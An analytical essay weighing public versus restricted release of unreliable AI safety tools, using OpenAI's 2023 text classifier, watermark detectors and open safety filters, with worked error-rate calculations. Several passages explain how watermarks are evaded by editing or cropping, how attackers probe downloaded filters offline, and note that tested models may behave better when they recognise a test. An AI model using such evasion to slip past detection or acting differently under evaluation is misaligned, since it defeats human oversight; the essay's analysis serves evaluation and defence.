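# Should developers publicly release safety tools they know to be unreliable?

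## OpenAI's withdrawn text detector and the question it raised

AI developers also build tools to limit the harm AI does, such as filters for dangerous requests and detectors of machine-written text. These tools make mistakes, and the developer usually learns how often before anyone else does. It then has to decide whether to offer the tool to everyone, to a few approved users, or to nobody until it works better. The same decision comes up with polygraphs, medical tests and the scores that courts use to estimate a defendant's chance of rearrest.

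On 31 January 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a free public detector of AI-written text while calling it "not fully reliable". It reversed that decision on 20 July and withdrew the detector, citing its low rate of accuracy. OpenAI had measured that accuracy before the launch and published the figures in the launch announcement.

### A detector released with its faults listed

ChatGPT had been public for two months when the detector appeared, and New York City, Los Angeles and other big school districts had begun to block it, as O'Brien and Gecker (2023) reported in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*. At least one school official was already counting on the detector the day it came out. A technology specialist in a Maryland district told them that he expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection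 service was in place. OpenAI's announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), said that a good detector could help with automated misinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty, and chatbots that pose as humans.

The detector was itself a language model. OpenAI collected texts that it believed people had written, split each into a prompt and a response, and had a range of models from OpenAI and other organisations respond to the same prompts. It then trained the classifier on the pairs of human and AI text. Users pasted in at least 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 words, and got one of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's work on making its systems safer, told O'Brien and Gecker that the company did not know what kind of pattern the classifier relied on.

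OpenAI tested the classifier on what it called a "challenge set" of English texts. The classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts "likely AI-written" and missed the other 74% (false negatives). It also wrongly gave that label to 9% of the human-written texts (false positives). OpenAI deliberately required a very high score for a "likely" label, which reduced false positives but meant missing most AI-written text.

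The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* also reports the "area under the curve" from OpenAI's tests, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Judged only on OpenAI's validation set, the classifier and an earlier OpenAI detector would both have looked excellent, with scores of 0.97 and 0.95. On the challenge set, the classifier scored 0.66 and the earlier detector scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

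The announcement also listed six limitations:

1. The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and it mislabelled some longer ones too.
2. It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with high confidence.
3. It did significantly worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code.
4. It could not classify very predictable text. A list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it.
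5. People could edit AI output to evade it, and OpenAI did not know whether detectors would have the advantage in the long run.
6. On text very different from its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong.

At least as important, OpenAI had not yet evaluated the classifier on student essays, automated disinformation campaigns or chat transcripts, according to The Decoder. These correspond to the three problems that the announcement said a good detector could help with. A teacher who read the 9% false positive rate in February 2023 was therefore seeing a figure measured on other kinds of text.

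OpenAI's advice on how to use the results was stricter in its announcement than on the tool's web page. In the announcement, OpenAI warned against using the classifier as a "primary decision-making tool" and called it a complement to other methods. On the web page, which Tangermann quoted in *We Tested OpenAI's New AI-Detector and Uhhhhh*, it asked only that a result not be "the sole piece of evidence". A teacher who relies mainly on a flag, plus a vague feeling that the prose is too smooth for the student, is following the web page's advice but not the announcement's.

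OpenAI said it released the detector to get feedback on "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". The launch was in effect an experiment on the public, and OpenAI openly described it as one. The result is unclear. In the withdrawal notice, OpenAI wrote that it was working to incorporate feedback and researching better ways to establish where a text came from, but it did not report what the feedback had been or give new error rates.

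OpenAI's later guidance for teachers was blunter. Its September 2023 answer to whether detectors work was "In short, no", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits that AI Writing Detectors Don't Work*. By September 2026 the answer in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* was "not in our experience", and the company declined to comment on other developers' tools. It also said there that a detector it had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and that there were signs of a disproportionate effect on students learning English as a second language. Other companies' detectors stayed on the market throughout. When OpenAI withdrew its own, Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* noted that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin had recently reported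 checking 65 million essays in three months.

### What a flag was worth

The figures of 26% and 9% measure how often the classifier flags text whose origin is already known. A teacher who sees a flag doesn't know the origin and wants to know the probability that the flag is correct, which is called its predictive value. That depends on both the error rates and the base rate, the share of all essays that are AI-written.

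If the challenge-set error rates held for 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 (9%) of the 900 human-written ones. Only 26 of those 107 flags, or 24%, would be correct, so about three in four flagged students would have written their own essays. Of the 893 essays not flagged, 74 would be AI-written, so a clean result would lower the chance that an essay was AI-written only from 10% to 8.3%.

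If half of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the classifier correctly flags 130 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 45 human-written ones, so a flag is right 74% of the time. The absence of a flag is still weak evidence, since it lowers the chance of AI authorship only from 50% to 45%.

The tool is the same in both cases, and what stays constant is its likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should multiply the prior odds. For a flag it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate:

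odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (0.26 / 0.09) ≈ odds before the flag × 2.9

Odds of 1 to 9 become 2.9 to 9, which is the 24% above. Even odds become 2.9 to 1, which is the 74%. For a clean result the factor is 0.74 / 0.91, or about 0.81, which is so close to 1 that the result is almost no evidence. The formula also shows what OpenAI's word "complement" could reasonably mean. A flag can inform a teacher who has independent grounds to think there is an even chance that a particular essay is AI-written. But if a teacher runs the whole class's essays through the detector without such grounds, the flags will mostly fall on innocent students, unless AI use in that class is already common.

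The full set of labels makes the problem even clearer. The second and third columns of this table give OpenAI's challenge-set figures as The Decoder reported them, and the last column is calculated from them in the same way.

| Label | Share of human-written texts | Share of AI-written texts | Chance that a text with this label is AI-written, if 10% of all texts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | 5% | 2% | 4% |
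| Unlikely | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Unclear | 50% | 34% | 7% |
| Possibly | 21% | 28% | 13% |
| Likely | 9% | 26% | 24% |

If 10% of essays were AI-generated, an essay labeled "likely AI-generated" was still probably written by a human. The labels "unlikely" and "unclear" provided the same evidence about whether AI had written a text. Half of all human writing was labeled "unclear", so the tool would usually not have helped an honest student clear herself. Counting "possibly" as a flag as well would have caught 54% of AI text, but it would also have flagged 30% of human text, and at the same base rate, the share of flagged essays that were AI-generated would have fallen to 17%.

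Even a much better detector produces mostly false flags when few essays are AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and only 5% of human-written ones. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right, but if 1% are, only about 16% are right. Schnell also warns that most people read "98% AI-generated" as the probability that AI wrote the text, though the number may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. For instance, the 2023 classifier's "likely" label required an internal score above 0.98, yet three in four of its flags were wrong in the example where 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written.

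### Unreliable for which use?

A safety tool here means a detector, filter, test or score meant to reveal or reduce a harm. It is separate from the AI system or person it checks, so whether to release a risky AI model is a different question. A tool is known to be unreliable when the developer's own tests show errors so frequent that no one should base a decision on a single result alone. OpenAI's classifier meets both definitions, according to OpenAI's own evidence.

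But a tool too weak for one decision can be adequate for another. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 100,000 online reviews is AI-written, but not which ones. If 10% are, the classifier will flag about 10.7% of the reviews. Subtracting the 9% false positive rate and dividing by the 17-point gap between the true and false positive rates gives 10%, to within about a point. The classifier can therefore estimate the overall share quite well, even though most of the reviews it flags are human-written. This works only if the error rates are accurate for those texts. If the true false positive rate on the reviews were 5%, the same calculation would produce a share below zero.

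Detectors' error rates vary widely from one kind of text to another. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) tested OpenAI's classifier on human-written abstracts of computer science papers. The classifier labelled 3.7% of them "possibly" AI-generated and none "likely", its strictest label, compared with 21% and 9% of the human-written texts in OpenAI's challenge set. Schnell compares two studies of other detectors whose results also seem to conflict. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays by non-native writers of English, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them. Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised admissions test, and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native writers. Schnell concludes that a validation result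 applies to a tool only under the conditions in which it was tested. That seems right, and it means that calling a detector "reliable" is incomplete without stating the population and purpose.

There is also a limit that no engineering removes. If half of all texts come from people and half from AI, Schnell notes, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are. It is 0 when they are statistically identical and 1 when no text that a person might write could also come from the AI. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this kind of reasoning to universities. An examiner generally does not know how a particular student normally writes and must allow for every sort of student at once. Any detector that sees only the one text, and is sensitive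 enough to be useful, will then make false accusations at a rate that depends on how far student writing overlaps with AI output.

The argument proves that the floor exists but does not show how high it is. Recent measurements suggest that it is low for some detectors and some texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of commercial detectors, found that Pangram could keep false positives within a cap of 0.5% and still detect AI text. In the example of 1,000 essays, that cap would mean four or five false flags instead of 81. A rival, GPTZero, missed around half or more of AI-written passages in most genres after they had been run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to what a detector can do now, but they still illustrate the position of a developer whose detector is unreliable.

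Even the better detectors' error rates depend on which results the user counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays written before ChatGPT existed and found very low false positive rates for both. Both rates rose when the analysis also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose roughly tenfold when the analysis both counted "mixed" and accepted lower-confidence results. A university can therefore make a reliable detector unreliable by setting a loose rule for what counts as AI use.

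### What there is to release, and to whom

A developer with such a tool can separately release access to it, its code and trained model, and its error rates. In 2019 OpenAI released a detector for the output of its language model GPT-2 as a model that others could study and run. It detected about 95% of that output, which OpenAI judged too low for the detector to stand alone, and OpenAI conceded that access would help adversaries evade it. In 2023 OpenAI let people use the classifier through a website and published its error rates. Offering it only through a website let OpenAI withdraw it later, which would not have been possible with a model people had downloaded. A developer that keeps an unreliable detector private can still publish its error rates, which would warn buyers of similar products.

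Public release here means that anyone may use the tool, whether or not the developer publishes the code. Restricted release means that only users approved by the developer may use it. OpenAI now does both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public verification tool for images and audio made with its products. OpenAI also has a new text watermark, a hidden signal that the model puts into its writing, but access to the detector starts with researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the 2023 announcement and has since left OpenAI, told Byrne (2026) in December 2026, for *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*, that he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

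A developer in OpenAI's place has three options. It can release the tool to everyone and state the error rates, reasoning that people are better off with weak evidence honestly described than with none. It can restrict the tool to approved users, such as researchers or journalists, who are trained to interpret doubtful results and can report faults without exposing the public to them. Or it can withhold the tool until validation shows that it meets a set standard on the people and texts it will be used on.

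Which of these is right depends largely on four points. The first is whether people who have read a warning give a result less weight, or whether seeing "likely AI-generated" on a screen makes them disregard the warning. The second is how schools, courts and employers use the tool, since a developer can advise against treating a flag as proof but cannot prevent it. The third is the danger that a clean result will persuade someone that a text or a person is safe when the result is too weak to mean much. The fourth is whether public use improves the tool, as OpenAI hoped in January 2023, or mainly teaches people how to get around it.

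## The case for public release with the error rates stated

Supporters of publicly releasing an unreliable tool give four reasons. Developers cannot foresee every way the tool will fail in use. Outsiders can check it only if they have access to it. People who may be judged using the tool should be able to try it. And if a careful developer keeps its tool private, people will turn to vendors who disclose less.

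The complaint about access has become common since the European Union's AI Act began requiring companies to mark AI output so that software can recognise it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objected that the law's promise of clear information is "being met, on paper, by detectors most of those people cannot reach". Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat but has no access to a detector learns nothing from the mark.

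Scott Aaronson, who proposed a text watermark while at OpenAI in 2022, has heard the same complaint from other academics. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson praised Google for watermarking Gemini's text but regretted that it "heavily restricted who gets to detect the watermark". The watermark was therefore of limited use to his colleagues, who had been "begging" him for a way to tell whether students were cheating with AI. In December he told Byrne that he was disappointed by the lack of public detectors but "gratified" to see the EU law pass. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks a proper watermarking scheme should include a service that lets anyone check a text.

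These writers want the public to have a detector that works. The case for releasing one that often fails is harder to make and depends on how strong the four reasons are.

### How well the four reasons hold up

Developers do miss failures that outsiders find quickly. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's public detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI-generated images after cropping, according to the European Broadcasting Union's survey of new detectors (EBU, 2026). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The EBU also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

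But cropping is one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture, so Meta could have foreseen this failure. A few hundred approved journalists would probably have found both problems too. The evidence supports letting outsiders test a tool, but not necessarily letting everyone use it.

Supporters of public release can reply that approved testers tend to resemble one another. OpenAI accepts applications for its new text detector from research and academic institutions that study text provenance, detection reliability, or how people understand the results, so a schoolteacher in Romania who wants to check homework does not qualify. If the detector fails on 15-year-olds' essays in Romanian, the approved researchers may never notice.

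OpenAI's test of its text watermark, textGrain, reported on the same help page, illustrates the point about outside checking. The watermark slightly alters how the model makes its random choices between words. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English with AI, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages, and measured how often the detector found the watermark. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector found it in 69.0% of the Spanish texts and 42.2% of the Romanian ones, before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was weaker.

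For Spanish, a flag from the new detector has a likelihood ratio of 69 (0.69 / 0.01), compared with 2.9 for the 2023 classifier. If one text in ten is of the kind each detector looks for, a flag from the new detector would be right about 88% of the time and a flag from the old one about 24%. The two figures measure different things, since the new detector looks only for OpenAI's own watermark, and OpenAI warns that paraphrasing or translating a text can hide it. Still, OpenAI gave everyone the much weaker detector in 2023 and now reserves the stronger one for approved researchers, so unreliability alone cannot explain which one the public got.

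Someone without access has to take the 1% on trust. Even a person with access would need a lot of it. To measure a false positive rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, at the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500

texts that certainly lack the watermark. A teacher who tries 100 old essays learns much less. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a one in five chance that the detector flagged no more than one of them.

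Casual public access is a poor substitute for an audit, and companies limit how much the public can use their tools. According to *Content provenance*, OpenAI applies strict rate limits to its public service for checking images and audio. It also tells users not to send repeated queries to work out how to remove a watermark. Organisations can apply for higher limits, so a researcher who wants to test the public tool on a large scale may still need OpenAI's approval.

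Outsiders can also check a detector without it being open to everyone. OpenAI is already working on textGrain with researchers at Cornell University, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia. It also plans to publish the technology as open source, which would let anyone test the method with their own secret key, but not the detector OpenAI runs with its own key and settings. Only researchers OpenAI has chosen can test that detector.

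I think fairness to the people a tool judges is a better argument for public release than either of these, because it does not depend on finding faults. Anthropic began watermarking text from its chatbot Claude worldwide on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the company had released no detector by 13 August. The mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, and it appears even when someone asks Claude to proofread their own writing. Suppose a job applicant writes a cover letter and has Claude correct the grammar. She cannot find out whether the letter carries a mark that an employer might one day be able to read.

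The same access would help an applicant who had Claude write the whole letter, because she could keep paraphrasing and checking it until the watermark disappeared. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* raises the related worry that if people treat watermark detection as the authoritative test of AI use, technically skilled users will escape suspicion more easily than they do now, while readers will take a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing even when the writer had good reason to use AI. A university could answer much of the fairness argument without opening the detector to everyone, by letting an accused student run her own earlier essays through it.

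When developers withhold a tool, people do turn to commercial vendors. Aaronson mostly sends his colleagues to Pangram because they could not use Google's text detector. Pangram looks for patterns typical of AI writing and needs no watermark. But the 2025 audit of commercial detectors suggests that Pangram is far more accurate than OpenAI's 2023 classifier was, so a professor who lost access to the classifier and bought Pangram instead was better off. A weak detector that is free and comes from a well-known company could even draw people away from a stronger one.

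The premise is more convincing for watermarks because only the company that holds the secret key, or a partner it trusts, can check for its watermark. If the company keeps its detector private, no competitor can offer a substitute.

Vendors probably don't disclose less than the laboratories do, either. OpenAI was unusually frank in 2023, when it published its text classifier's 26% detection rate and 9% false positive rate. It gives no error rates for images or audio in the launch post, help page or developer documentation for its 2026 verification tool. People can use that tool freely, but without those rates they can't calculate how likely a result is to be wrong.

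### What OpenAI and Google opened to the public, and why

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI previewed a verification tool that looks for signs that its products made or edited an uploaded image. The tool checks for Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file that can show who issued it, which model made the image and when. It also checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI has adopted. The credentials hold more detail, but a screenshot removes them, while the watermark is part of the image and often survives. On 31 July OpenAI added support for audio files and a version that other organisations can build into their own software. The tool now accepts PDFs too.

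Most of OpenAI's reasons concern users. It wrote that people need a way to detect the signals so that they can interpret what they see with more confidence, and it mentioned journalists assessing sources and platforms deciding what to do with a file. It also hoped to help build a system of marks that works across companies, which would serve both the industry and the public. OpenAI admitted that "No detection method is foolproof".

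OpenAI's launch post and help page do not explain how to report a wrong result. OpenAI also does not store uploaded files unless the law requires it, and does not train its models on them. This protects users' privacy but means OpenAI learns little from a failed check unless the user reports it. The stated purpose of the 2023 release, by contrast, was to get feedback.

Google opened its detector in stages. In May 2025 it announced a website for journalists, media professionals and researchers, who had to join a waiting list (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Six months later it let everyone check images in the Gemini app, while it kept testing the website with journalists (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By May 2026 people had used the checks in Gemini 50 million times, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content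 was created and edited*.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened the SynthID Detector website to everyone. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave a reason that again concerns users, writing that clear context "helps you make informed decisions about what to trust" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Google's published sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", so a user cannot tell whether AI created the whole file or changed a small part of it. Google also warns there that the file may have changed since.

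The website solves one problem with the earlier public tools. Simons (2026) pointed out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini could recognise only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's tool only OpenAI's. The new site recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Hof (2026) explains in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* that if 100 companies run the same open model and each marks the output with its own key, a reader who finds a suspicious post has to consult 100 detectors. Public access to all of them would be almost useless. Google's site reduces that burden, but only for companies that use SynthID, and Simons complained that visitors must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

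The law better explains why developers watermark text than why they release public detectors. OpenAI says it watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU to comply with the AI Act and an accompanying code of practice, which it has signed. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), following the code would create a presumption of compliance once the European Commission approved it. A company therefore has a motive to mark text whether or not readers can check the mark. OpenAI and Google do not mention reputation in these announcements. Commercial interest once discouraged watermarking, at least at OpenAI. Aaronson recalls that its leaders decided against watermarking text mainly because they feared that customers would leave for a competitor that did not do so.

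Text is still the exception. Google originally planned for its website to check text too, but the public version handles only images, video and audio. OpenAI makes the same distinction. This helps explain Aaronson's disappointment in December, since his colleagues need to check essays.

The companies have also been more cautious with detectors that work without a watermark. Nvidia's new video detector looks for statistical traces of AI generation, much as the 2023 classifier did with text. Nvidia intends it for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, and offers the public only a demonstration version, which gave the EBU mixed results. Google likewise began with a group of trusted partners when it launched a service that can spot content from other companies' models, and said it would use their feedback to refine the service.

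The detectors that OpenAI and Google opened to the public in 2026 are weaker support for releasing unreliable tools than they first appear. They often miss AI content but should rarely flag a file that AI never touched. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" AI generation, although an edited photograph can carry one too. The 2023 classifier both missed AI text and flagged human writing, and neither company has offered the public a tool like it since.

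### Why OpenAI's verifier does not clear a file

The 2023 classifier could label a text "very unlikely" to be AI-generated. OpenAI's new verifier can only report that an OpenAI tool probably processed a file, and if it finds no signal, the result is inconclusive.

The software version runs two checks on an image and reports each separately, with no overall verdict. It counts Content Credentials as "detected" only if they pass validation, name OpenAI as the issuer and record that AI generated the content. Credentials from another company therefore produce "not_detected", even if they show that its AI made the image. The SynthID check reports only whether the software recognises a watermark. A screenshot of a ChatGPT image may fail the Content Credentials check but pass the SynthID check.

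A file made with OpenAI's tools can fail both the credentials check and the watermark check. It may be older than the watermarks or come from a product that does not add them, or someone may have stripped the credentials and compressed the image until the watermark became unreadable. If the tool reported "not made with OpenAI" in these cases, the report would be false. Giving no conclusion avoids that error but does not reduce the number of files the tool misses.

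In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, OpenAI's tools made 300, other companies' AI made 200, and cameras took 500. If 80% of OpenAI's images keep a readable signal and the tool never flags anything else, it reports a signal in 240 images and none in the other 760. Only 60 of those 760 came from OpenAI, so taking "no signal" to mean "not made with OpenAI" would be wrong about 8% of the time. But users usually want to know whether a picture is real, and 260 of the 760 are AI-made, so taking "no signal" to mean "real photograph" would be wrong about 34% of the time.

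The table shows what would happen if the watermark became more durable, or if the tool covered more companies.

| Detector | Images with no signal | AI-made images among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds OpenAI's marks, 80% survive | 760 | 260 | 34% |
| Finds OpenAI's marks, all survive | 700 | 200 | 29% |
| Finds every company's marks, 80% survive | 600 | 100 | 17% |

In this example, covering the other companies' images with an imperfect watermark would help more than perfecting the watermark on OpenAI's. This is a good argument for a shared detector such as Google's, although it will still miss images from any AI model without a watermark it recognises.

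OpenAI could publish the survival rate of the signals and let users calculate for themselves, but that rate depends on what has happened to the file. It may be close to 100% for an original download and much lower for a picture that people have cropped and reposted several times. If a forger has deliberately removed the signals, the rate is close to zero, and the absence of a signal is then no evidence. A single average would therefore mislead most in the cases where someone is trying to deceive. OpenAI could still publish separate rates for common changes, such as a screenshot or a moderate crop, and the case for public release with stated error rates seems to require this.

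Google drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of watermark. As of March 2026, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* told Gemini users that if the check found no SynthID watermark, Google's AI had not created or edited the file, though another company's might have. It made an exception for unclear cases, such as very simple images or very small edits. The photographed screen that the EBU tested shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI's wording is better, but users can still draw the same conclusion on their own. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns of this danger, that detectors may create false confidence in what seems genuine.

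The rule also doesn't help when the tool correctly finds a signal but the user misreads it. If a news photographer uses ChatGPT to remove a scratch from a real photograph, the verifier may report the same signal as for an invented scene. An editor who then rejects the photograph as fake is mistaken, even though the tool correctly detected that an OpenAI product had processed the file. OpenAI warns that a signal does not show how far its tools generated or edited the content, so the user has to find that out some other way.

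### Filters and testing tools that anyone can download

AI companies have gone further with tools meant for other developers. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that anyone could download and that classifies a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. Google followed in 2024 with ShieldGemma, a set of similar filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, checks each message against a content policy that the developer writes. Anthropic released Petri the same month. It tests a model by having one AI hold simulated conversations with it and another score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception.

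The companies mostly gave research reasons for these releases. Meta encouraged researchers to adapt Llama Guard to new needs, and Google presented ShieldGemma as a resource for researchers and developers. OpenAI called gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview and asked safety researchers for feedback. Anthropic argued that no single organisation could find all the ways AI systems might fail.

The developers also admitted limits. Meta warned that carefully written prompts might fool Llama Guard, which it had trained mainly on English. OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also needs more time and computing power. When Petri tests a model, the model may detect that the conversation is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would.

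For tools like these, the arguments about unforeseen failures and outside checking are much stronger. Before relying on a downloaded filter, a company can run it on 10,000 of its own past messages without a rate limit or anyone's permission. It can then adjust or reject the filter.

Frequent false positives can be acceptable when each one does little harm. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to a chatbot is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block 90 that are harmful and 1,998 that are harmless, so about 96% of its flags will be wrong. That error rate would be disastrous in a tool that accused students of cheating, but a chatbot user who is wrongly blocked only has to rephrase a question. The operator might reasonably accept that, or might send flagged requests to a slower and more accurate check.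 Whether a tool is too unreliable to release therefore depends on what happens to the people it wrongly flags, and a developer that publishes error rates without knowing this has told users only part of what they need.

Attackers can download the filters too. They can try millions of wordings on their own computers until they find some that a filter misses, and the developer will never see the attempts. Meta can publish a better Llama Guard, but it can't recall the old copies, and a company that still runs one remains vulnerable to every trick that attackers have found against it.

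## The case for restricted release, and the laws that bear on it

A developer that runs a tool on its own servers and approves each user keeps control that it would lose by releasing a downloadable filter. It can correct errors as users report them and cut off anyone who misuses the results. Supporters of the middle view argue that this control lets experts learn from an unreliable tool while keeping it from people who would act on its results alone.

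One argument for restricted release is that it limits how many people a tool's errors can harm. Turnitin reported checking 65 million essays in three months of 2023. At that volume, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could raise up to 650,000 false flags, and each would reach a teacher with a student's name on it. If fifty research groups each tried the same detector on 10,000 human-written texts, they would see about 5,000 false flags, and nobody would face an accusation. The researchers would also recognise the errors because they would know where their texts came from, which a teacher usually doesn't.

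On 5 October 2026, OpenAI restricted access to the detector for textGrain, the watermark it is adding to text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. It did so because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, and OpenAI decides case by case. Approved applicants learn whether the detector finds an OpenAI watermark, but nothing about the user or the conversation.

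### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, then a random number determines which one it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the ordinary random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text repeatedly uses the words those numbers make more likely.

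In the scheme that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key gives each candidate word a number R between 0 and 1. If p is the word's probability, the model picks the word with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are then about 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". After other words the key would give other numbers, and over many such choices "grey" would still win 40% of the time. The detector does not need to know the probabilities. It recomputes R for the word it sees and gives that word a score of

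−ln(1 − R) = −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.2

In text without the watermark these scores average 1. In watermarked text they run higher, because words with a high R tend to win.

Under Aaronson's scheme, a model given the same key and prompt gives the same answer every time. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a rival watermark, describes how textGrain avoids this drawback. At each step, textGrain uses the key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random scores, one row for each block. It also uses the key to select a column of the table. It then makes blocks with high scores in that column more likely, up to a fixed limit, and draws the word with fresh randomness. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps the probability the model originally gave it.

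To detect the watermark, OpenAI's software rebuilds the blocks and the table, looks up the score of the block that each word belongs to, and converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1. It then adds up the results over the whole passage, according to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*:

T = −Σ ln(1 − Y)

For n tokens of unmarked text, T averages n and has a standard deviation of √n. A passage of 200 unmarked tokens therefore scores about 200 and exceeds 234 only 1% of the time, so a detector that flags scores above 234 has a 1% false positive rate at that length. At 400 tokens, the cut-off for the same rate is about 448, which lowers the average score per token needed for a flag from 1.17 to 1.12. Longer marked passages are easier to detect because the signal grows in proportion to their length and the noise only with its square root.

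Watermarks have an important advantage over detectors based on writing style, because the key's numbers don't depend on how a person writes. A student who is still learning English should therefore be no more likely than anyone else to be falsely flagged. Repeated phrases could distort the total, so OpenAI's detector scores each run of preceding words only the first time it appears.

### What OpenAI's figures mean for a flagged text

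OpenAI's figures all assume a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Rijo reports that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Anthropic points out that "2 + 2 =" has only one good continuation, which leaves no room for a watermark. Computer code also limits the model's choices.

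Editing reduces detection more, to 17% when 25% of the words were changed. Rijo gives that figure in a headline without stating the length of the passages, so it may not be directly comparable with the 80% or the 95%.

The table applies these rates to a set of texts, 10% of which carry the watermark. The last row is for OpenAI's 2023 classifier, where 10% of the texts are AI-written.

| Detector and text | Share caught | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that a clean result is wrong |
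|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 200 tokens of psychology | 80% | 90% | 2.2% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens of psychology | 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 65% | 8.5% |
| 2023 classifier | 26% | 24% | 8.3% |

Of 1,000 texts, 900 have no watermark, and nine of those are falsely flagged in each textGrain row. Editing doesn't change that number, but it reduces the correct flags from 80 to 17. If these were student essays, most students who used ChatGPT and then reworded the result would escape detection, while nine innocent students would still be under suspicion. A clean result on an edited text is also slightly weaker evidence than a clean result from the 2023 classifier.

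The 10% here is the share of texts with OpenAI's watermark, which may be much smaller than the share written with AI. If 10% of essays are AI-written but only half of those carry OpenAI's watermark, about 81% of flags on unedited 200-token passages are correct.

Changing a quarter of the words removes far more than a quarter of the signal, because the detector recomputes each word's score from the words before it. In Sander and colleagues' illustration of their watermark, the detector looks back three words, so a word keeps its score only if it and the three words before it are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 32% (0.75⁴) of words keep their scores, and roughly two-thirds of the signal is lost.

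Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain becomes undetectable after less editing than Aaronson's original scheme does. They considered a text of n words in which a fraction n^(−p) keep the watermark after editing, and the chance that the model picks a word other than its most likely one is about n^(−q). As the text gets longer, textGrain becomes undetectable if p + q is more than 1/2, whereas Aaronson's scheme becomes undetectable only if 2p + q is more than 1. In a text of 10,000 words where that chance is 10%, a detector would need about 10% of the words to keep textGrain's watermark, but only about 3% to keep Aaronson's. These percentages are rough because the theorem is about very long texts.

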